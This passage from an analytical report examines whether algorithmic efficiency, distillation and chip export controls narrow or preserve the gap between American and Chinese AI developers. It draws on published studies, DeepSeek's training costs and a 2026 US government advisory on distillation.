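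The growth in compute also lets us put real numbers into the lag formula, $L = \ln k / \ln g$. The table shows how large the gap in effective compute must be to produce China's average lag of seven months.

| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year (*g*) | Gap that produces a seven-month lag (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 3.8× |
| 3× | 15× | 4.9× |
| 10× | 50× | 9.8× |
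| 50× | 250× | 25× |

If efficiency grows tenfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, equally good methods and no special help should lag by about seven months. If it grows threefold, a follower with that little compute and the same seven-month lag must have closed half of the gap in some other way, for instance by distilling the leader's models.

The formula requires the frontier rate, but the estimates behind the tenfold figure include some gains that only followers get. The frontier rate is therefore probably below tenfold, which suggests that Chinese developers have had some help from distillation or have made better use of their chips. The estimates are too uncertain to show how large these effects are.

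### Gains that grow with compute

At the rate Ho and colleagues found, efficiency improved about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT group that studied meek models tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one part of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

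Most parts made little difference in a model with 3.6 million parameters. The largest saving, 1.87-fold, came from a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network within a stable range. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold saving over an older one, and a better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold saving. The usual schedules for changing the size of the adjustments during training differed by less than 5%.

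The improvements also yielded a smaller gain when combined than their separate results implied. Multiplying those results suggests that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original, so that swapping engines exaggerates how much engines have improved. Adding published estimates for the methods that the group did not test brings the total to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times less than 22,000-fold.

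The group then tested whether the gains depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute *C* grows. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs *m* times as much, where

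$$m \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. A rule from 2020 favoured larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that developers should increase both at the same rate. By the paper's formula, switching to the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

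Extending both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the transformer and a 3.7-fold gain from the newer rule. Everything else contributes 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold figure is still 6.5 times larger, and better data could explain part of the difference.

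The total is extrapolated from experiments that used at most around 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The LSTMs may also have done badly because nobody has spent years learning to scale them, as many people have with transformers. The 88% share is more robust than the total, since the two changes account for most of the gain in every variant the group tried.

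If this is right, much of the progress researchers measured came from a few old inventions becoming more valuable, rather than from a stream of new ones. The paper illustrates this with a series of ever larger modern models. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doesn't grow at all. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the results, gives a 21,400-fold gain for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but a 155-fold gain for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

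Transformers help both states, but their steeper curve puts the one with fewer chips at a greater disadvantage. With a seventh of the leader's compute, a follower would have a loss above the floor 14% higher than the leader's if both used LSTMs, and 20% higher if both used transformers. The follower's lag in months changes much less, because the leader also gets a larger reduction in loss from its own growth in compute.

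### How much compute is enough?

A method that needs scale doesn't necessarily need frontier scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the full study from Josephson's team, found that such methods made the smaller models in its experiments worse and had little net effect on the larger ones.

One of their examples is the mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token. They estimate its gain at about sevenfold and think it is largest above 10²³ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counted it as twofold at every scale. Forethought cites two newer studies that found gains of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. The two studies differ on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. If the newer studies are right, scale-dependent innovations account for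 more than 88% of past progress.

Yet the best-known user of this design is DeepSeek, which has far less compute than the leading developers. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than V3. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as roughly an 11-fold gain, though other improvements contributed to it and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute was evidently large enough to benefit. Scale-dependent methods may therefore widen the gap between both countries' leading companies and their universities and small firms more than the gap between the leading companies themselves.

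Careful filtering of training data may help developers with little compute more than it helps the leaders. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering fell as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The finding doesn't extend to new data, such as the practice environments that American companies buy for reinforcement learning.

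Reinforcement learning probably benefits larger models more. A model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving earlier. Forethought considers this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence matters more each year because so much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

### Below the frontier and at it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson looked at real models instead of laboratory ones for *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the regression

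$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.79\,\log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the score corrected for lucky guesses and *c* is training compute. The term $\delta_t$ captures the progress that all developers share by a given release period, $\nu_j$ captures a developer's own methods, or "secret sauce", and $\varepsilon$ captures whatever is specific to one model. Ten times the compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2.

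Dividing the other terms by 0.79 converts them into compute. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, $\delta_t$ rose by 0.69, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is a little over threefold a year, close to what Ho and colleagues found. All the measured gain came before mid-2024, though with so few periods this could be noise.

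Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, Alibaba's Qwen team about seven times, Google six and DeepSeek 2.3. The estimate for OpenAI is about ten, but it is so uncertain that the true figure could be one, which would mean no advantage. There is no sign in these figures that American developers as a group had better methods than Chinese ones. Small models that do well on tests also raise a developer's figure, so Microsoft's may be high largely because of its Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as a good example of what synthetic data can do.

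The researchers then split two kinds of progress into their sources. The first is the rise in the best score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the fall in size of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table gives each source's contribution in log-odds, rounded.

| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
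|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which alone more than accounts for the better score. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. At the 15% threshold, the compute needed fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this saving. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold.

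People who think cheaper training erodes leads can cite the 50-fold fall, and people who think it keeps leaders ahead can cite the 80% to 90%. The findings are compatible because they measure different things. The 50-fold fall is in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, which by definition only better methods can lower. The 80% to 90% is compute's share of the rise in the best score, which depends on everything a developer adds. Leading developers added far more compute than efficiency over these years, so compute's large share partly reflects how they chose to spend their money.

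Compute's share of growth at the frontier is also less certain than it looks. The researchers start from Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for its period, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which used roughly 25 times the compute. For GPT-4.5, they used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶. If the comparison starts from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, compute grew 20-fold instead of 5,000-fold. With 7.5-fold shared progress, compute then accounts for about 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, down from 81%. It is still the larger part, as it is when the researchers leave out every model with an outside estimate of this kind.

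The study also relies mainly on one benchmark and ends in March 2025. Repeating the analysis with hard mathematics problems gave similar results, with 11-fold shared progress. More importantly, the study excludes reasoning models, because the researchers had no data on the compute they use while answering. Adding the ten excluded models made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale. If compute now grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, compute accounts for only about 40% of the growth in effective compute.

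Shared progress would not make compute matter less to the race. It raises every developer's score, so it explains why models improve over time but not why one developer is ahead of another at a given moment. That lead comes from compute, private methods and luck with a particular model. Across the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation in scores, more than any other factor. A follower short of chips can therefore gain a great deal from efficiency each year and still remain behind.

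### An experiment on scale

Nobody has publicly measured whether recent efficiency gains grow or shrink with compute at the budgets that leading developers use. Released models can't show which, because developers choose their budgets and methods together. Whitfill recommends experiments in which the researcher assigns both.

A suitable experiment would compare complete training recipes, including data and reinforcement learning, from, say, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Researchers would use each recipe to train models at 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, then test them on long tasks that no developer had seen. At each budget, they would calculate how much more compute an older recipe needs to match a newer one. Comparing recipes only a few years apart avoids the problem with LSTMs, which nobody in the race still uses. Swapping only the data, or only the model design, would show which part of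 the gain depends on scale.

If the 2026 recipe has the same advantage at every compute budget, efficiency gains help large and small developers equally, and the compute ratio between the United States and China can be taken at face value. If the advantage keeps growing up to 10²⁴ FLOP, that would support the view that efficiency gains keep leaders ahead. If it shrinks as budgets grow, developers with less compute gain more, which the erosion view requires.

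At DeepSeek's reported costs, a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $150,000 and one of 10²⁴ about $1.5 million. The whole experiment, including repeated runs and tuning, would cost perhaps $10 million. That is too much for most universities, but a government that spends far more on enforcing chip controls could easily afford it. So could a frontier developer, which may already know the answer from its own tests.

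## What it costs to follow the frontier

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, for about $5.6 million. That figure covers one successful training run by a company that already had the chips, the staff and a tested training method, though many people took it as the price of competing with OpenAI. Anyone else who wants to follow the frontier has to pay for the chips, staff and method too.

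### What the $5.6 million covers

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made so that it could sell to China under export controls. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours costs $5.576 million.

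DeepSeek says this figure excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. Because the figure is a rental price for chips, it also excludes salaries. It apparently excludes the cost of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning during post-training, too.

The number itself is credible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6*ND* rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the GPU-hours for pretraining gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, about a third of the H800's top speed at the usual 16-bit precision, which is realistic for a well-run training job. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

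Three engineering choices kept V3's cost down. One was a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for any one token. A model that used all of them would need 18 times as many operations per token, but it would probably also be better, so the real saving is smaller than 18-fold.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed, but rounding errors can build up. The H800 adds 8-bit products with limited precision, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek therefore moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 values and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trial runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

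The third choice was a scheduling method called DualPipe. V3's experts are on different machines, and the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. DualPipe lets them compute on one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. If all of the communication happens during computation, training takes about half as long.

Of the three choices, only the mixture of experts reduces the number of operations, so only it counts as algorithmic efficiency. The other two increase the number of operations a dollar buys, so their savings don't appear in a comparison of training compute.

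Such comparisons are rough. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It offers a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute afterwards.

Even if the tenfold difference is real, DeepSeek was not necessarily ten times as efficient as its rivals at the time, because OpenAI released GPT-4o seven months before DeepSeek released V3. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, seven months of general progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.8, which leaves a factor of 2.6 attributable to DeepSeek. If it improves threefold a year, the remaining factor is about five.

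### Experiments cost more than final runs

DeepSeek has not published its research budget, but two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had to disclose theirs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what the two companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The table adds an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

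| Developer | Period | Research and training compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| Zhipu | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |

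The rest of the research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. If DeepSeek spent in similar proportions, a $5.6 million final run would imply total compute spending of $25–58 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may have been unusually frugal, or may have run many experiments that contributed to later models.

The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from assumed chip prices and utilisation. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, although the total still includes research on video. But the main finding would be overturned only if final runs took more than half of the money, and none of the three companies is close to that.

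A follower should be able to skip many experiments, because the leader has already found out what works. If it could skip all of them, it would spend about a tenth as much as OpenAI to reach a final run of the same size. For each dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax spent about a third as much on other research as OpenAI did, which is consistent with skipping some experiments. Zhipu spent three quarters as much. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion, because the data cover only two followers and the error bars are wide, but neither company came close to skipping all its experiments.

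Staff, customer service and marketing add to the cost. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53 million, and Zhipu spent $312 million in six months on revenue of $27 million. At those rates, staying some months behind the frontier costs $400–600 million a year. That is 70 to 110 times DeepSeek's famous figure, but about a twentieth of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025. A fair number of governments could afford this, though most startups can't.

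### Inventing better methods

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up for it only if it gains more from efficiency than the leader does. Suppose new methods multiply the leader's effective compute by $a_L$ and the follower's by $a_F$. A gap of *k* then becomes

$$k' = k\,\frac{a_L}{a_F}$$

Efficiency gains narrow the gap between a leader and a follower only if the follower gains by a larger factor. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. If the follower becomes six times as efficient and the leader twice, the gap shrinks to about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* applies this test to three ways of using compute more efficiently: inventing better methods, copying known ones, and learning from a rival's models.

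Only invention could take a follower past the leader, and a shortage of chips does give researchers a reason to look for savings. DeepSeek's training method GRPO is a good example. In reinforcement learning, developers often train a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO does without it. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, explains, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

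$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. DeepSeek saves the memory and computation that the second model would have needed.

Developers with little compute may also take more risks. A leader that tries an unproven method in its largest training run could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, so it has reason to keep using methods it knows work.

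However, leaders can run many more experiments, and some methods only show their value at large scale. Leaders also pay better. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, about half as much even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that invention probably favours developers with more compute, if it favours anyone.

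A developer without much compute can still find a valuable method, as DeepSeek did, but keeping the advantage is harder. DeepSeek published GRPO, its 8-bit training method and DualPipe, so any American company that found them useful could adopt them, raising $a_L$ as well as $a_F$.

### Copying known methods

Developers can sometimes copy a frontier advance quickly. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, knowing little more than the outline of its design. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used perhaps half the compute. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method in only about two weeks. Just knowing that something is possible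 helps a great deal, because a developer can then put its best people on it.

But a follower that copies a method instantly still has to train a model with it. At the growth rates in the previous section, the leader's effective compute grows two- to threefold during a three-month training run. Most followers also need time to work out which of the leader's choices mattered, and much of MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending on experiments presumably went toward this.

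Leaders copy too, since they read the academic literature and can study open-weight models in detail, and researchers move in both directions between large and small developers. Epoch AI cites research on other industries in which a 10% rise in similar firms' research spending raised a company's own market value by 2–3%. The comparison is loose because market value isn't compute, but an effect of that size would hardly close a tenfold gap. Copying therefore keeps followers from falling further behind but does little to bring them closer.

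### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation is more one-sided, because the follower gains more from a strong teacher than the leader gains from a weak one. DeepSeek published a clear demonstration in which it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples. Most were worked solutions that an intermediate version of its own R1 model had written and DeepSeek had filtered for correctness. Four of the smaller models came from Alibaba's Qwen series. The table gives their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH and GPQA Diamond.

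| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of R1's training compute. The real saving is much smaller, because this figure excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain the Qwen models.

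How much a follower saves depends on what it wants to match. The 7-billion model keeps 95% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge. The smallest model's 33.8% on GPQA Diamond isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only severalfold for a given GPQA score.

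Broader tests suggest savings closer to the second figure. Olmo 3, an open model from American researchers, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Since distillation was only one part of its training, sixfold is an upper bound on what distillation saved. OpenAI distills its "mini" models from larger ones that plausibly have several times as many parameters. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially ones that require a lot of knowledge.

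Epoch AI admits that it can't convert tokens, parameters and votes exactly into compute, but it judges that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. That seems reasonable for a follower that wants broad ability. A follower that only wants to match the leader in one area, such as competition mathematics, could save much more compute.

### How much Chinese developers owe to distillation

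Some researchers think distillation now matters less than it did for R1. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, counting 13 million exchanges with MiniMax, 3.4 million with Moonshot and 150,000 with DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimates that the exchanges with MiniMax and Moonshot came to 150–400 billion tokens. That is enough to make a real difference, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for the stage of training in which a model imitates good answers.

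Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had a negligible effect. But at the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. The upper figure is about what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into Qwen, so Lambert may be underestimating the effect, although some exchanges asked Claude to grade answers and others were about politically sensitive questions.

Lambert's main argument is that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. A follower can use answers from a rival's model to give its own a good start, but it has to pay for the rest of the training. Lambert's later *How distillation is used today* concludes that distillation is becoming less important as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, because its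 answers can be hard to fit into another developer's training.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees and adds that a follower does not need the good start. Beren's evidence is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining. This training raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, nearly as high as R1's. Beren works at Zyphra, which distills other companies' models, but anyone can check this evidence in DeepSeek's paper.

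But R1-Zero was not completely independent of American models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data. Since any developer that trains on the public web picks up such text, this kind of help is hard for a leader to prevent and doesn't particularly favour China.

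### The September 2026 advisory

The American government takes a much stronger view. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in violation of the developers' terms and likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' work and say it makes developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

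They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million "misleading", because it doesn't include the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. Their evidence is weak. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after DeepSeek had published the figure. Those models could have helped with later versions of V3, but not with the training run that cost $5.6 million. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to that run, so the claim could still be true.

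The "true cost" also depends on whose spending is counted. At roughly $25 per million output tokens, about the price of the best American models, buying 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000 and buying 100 billion would cost $2.5 million. The smaller purchase would barely change DeepSeek's figure, and the larger would raise it by less than half. The large omitted cost is what American companies spent to create the teacher models, which a follower never pays. For a follower's own budget, leaving out the cost of experiments matters more than leaving out the price of the data, and DeepSeek disclosed from the start that its figure excluded experiments.

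China denied the accusation the next day. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said it had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", described distillation as common practice in both countries, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). Associated Press (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance.

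China's Foreign Ministry is right that American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American developer that used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its own model. This was legal because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, whereas American companies forbid the equivalent use of their closed models. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry did not answer any of the allegations about individual companies. The companies did not comment either.

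The advisory makes a good case that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, especially as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all reported something similar in February. Its claim that distillation is the core of what those companies do is much weaker, because it doesn't estimate how much worse their models would have been without distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit of distillation.

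Kimi K3 shows how difficult this is. The agencies say Moonshot trained it with a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish. Both accounts could also be partly right if Moonshot used the data only in the last stage of training.

### Efficiency that depends on the leader

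If the agencies are right, some of the efficiency that analysts credit to Chinese developers comes from access to American models. In the earlier example, distillation narrows a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold, which leaves the follower 5.3 months behind if the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and 3.7 months behind if it grows 50-fold. Without distillation, these lags would eventually rise to 10.2 and 7.1 months. An analyst who saw only the lag with distillation might conclude that the follower had found better methods, and would then be surprised when it fell further behind after losing access.

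A follower also can't learn from a model until it can query it, so the leader's release date sets a minimum lag for abilities that the follower can get only by distillation. If the leader uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and the follower needs two more months to collect answers and train on them, the follower gets whatever that model can teach at least five months late. More chips would shorten the training but not the three-month wait.

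Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went too far when he said on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which had been one of its teachers. A student model can surpass its teacher if its developer adds, for example, better data or more reinforcement learning. It might also combine the strengths of several teachers, since the best model for programming need not be the best for mathematics. A follower that saves money by distilling can also spend it on inventing its own methods.

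So distillation can bring a follower close enough to overtake the leader, but it can't put the follower ahead by itself. To take the lead, a Chinese developer would need a method that American companies lacked and couldn't quickly copy, or enough chips to train and run larger models than it does today.

Cutting off access would probably slow Chinese developers without stopping them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent companies and milder for large technology firms with plenty of their own data. Beren expects Chinese developers to pay experts to write down how they solve problems, as American developers do. China has enough experts, but this is slower and much more expensive than querying a model. American companies spend billions of dollars a year on such data, several times the whole budget of MiniMax or Zhipu. Followers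 could share the cost or ask the state to pay it, but either way following the frontier would cost considerably more.

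## What export controls have done to Chinese efficiency and to the gap

Since October 2022 the American government has tried to keep the best AI chips from Chinese developers, while American developers have bought as many as they could get. If a shortage of chips makes developers more efficient, Chinese methods should have improved faster than American ones since then. If chips matter more than methods, China should have fallen further behind. The controls are therefore somewhat like an experiment, but a poor one, because the government has repeatedly changed the rules, many restricted chips have reached Chinese developers anyway, and nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

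### Tightening and loosening

Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, describes most of the changes since 2025.

| Date | What Washington did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese firms | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extended the controls to the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3 | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Folded the controls into a worldwide "AI Diffusion Rule" and restricted remote access to chips | Tighter |
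| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip | Looser |
| May 2026 | Stated that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries need a licence for the best chips | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

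The United States loosened its export controls in May 2025, apparently by accident. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the older restrictions, so dropping it seems to have let Malaysian or Singaporean subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy servers containing Blackwells, Nvidia's best chips at the time. The loophole stayed open for a year.

The H200 decision had little effect, in this case because Beijing blocked the imports. Kumar and Sahu (2026), in *From Chips to LLMs*, report that each of ten approved Chinese companies could buy up to 75,000 of the chips. Beijing told its officials to stop the imports in January 2026, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed in April that Nvidia had not sold any. Feith suggests that some Chinese officials wanted to force developers to buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and that others were holding out for Blackwells or already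 had better chips from elsewhere.

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in a data centre in Malaysia, or even in Virginia, without moving them across a border. The Biden administration issued a restriction on this in its last days, but the Trump administration withdrew it. A replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

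### The gap in chips

The controls have at least coincided with a growing gap in compute. Hannah Petrovic and Azeem Azhar, who write the newsletter Exponential View, estimate that America had three times as much AI compute as China in 2023 and almost eight times as much by early 2026. The estimate appears in their May 2026 report on a week of visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026). Every Chinese developer they met complained of a shortage of compute.

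China's own factories can't close this gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It expects Huawei's output in 2026 to equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which is 43 to 111 times less than the 6.9 million it expects for the United States.

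The lower estimate may be too pessimistic about Huawei. The company plans to ship 750,000 units of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, this year. Petrovic and Azhar consider it roughly equal to Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and a B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. If Huawei meets its target, its output will equal about 300,000 B300s, or one twenty-third of the American figure, a ratio close to Somala and Bye's.

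*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one large Chinese site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI bought satellite images of the campus, and the researchers counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat the units could remove. From that, they estimated that the computers could draw 286 megawatts across four buildings, one of which was not yet running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside.

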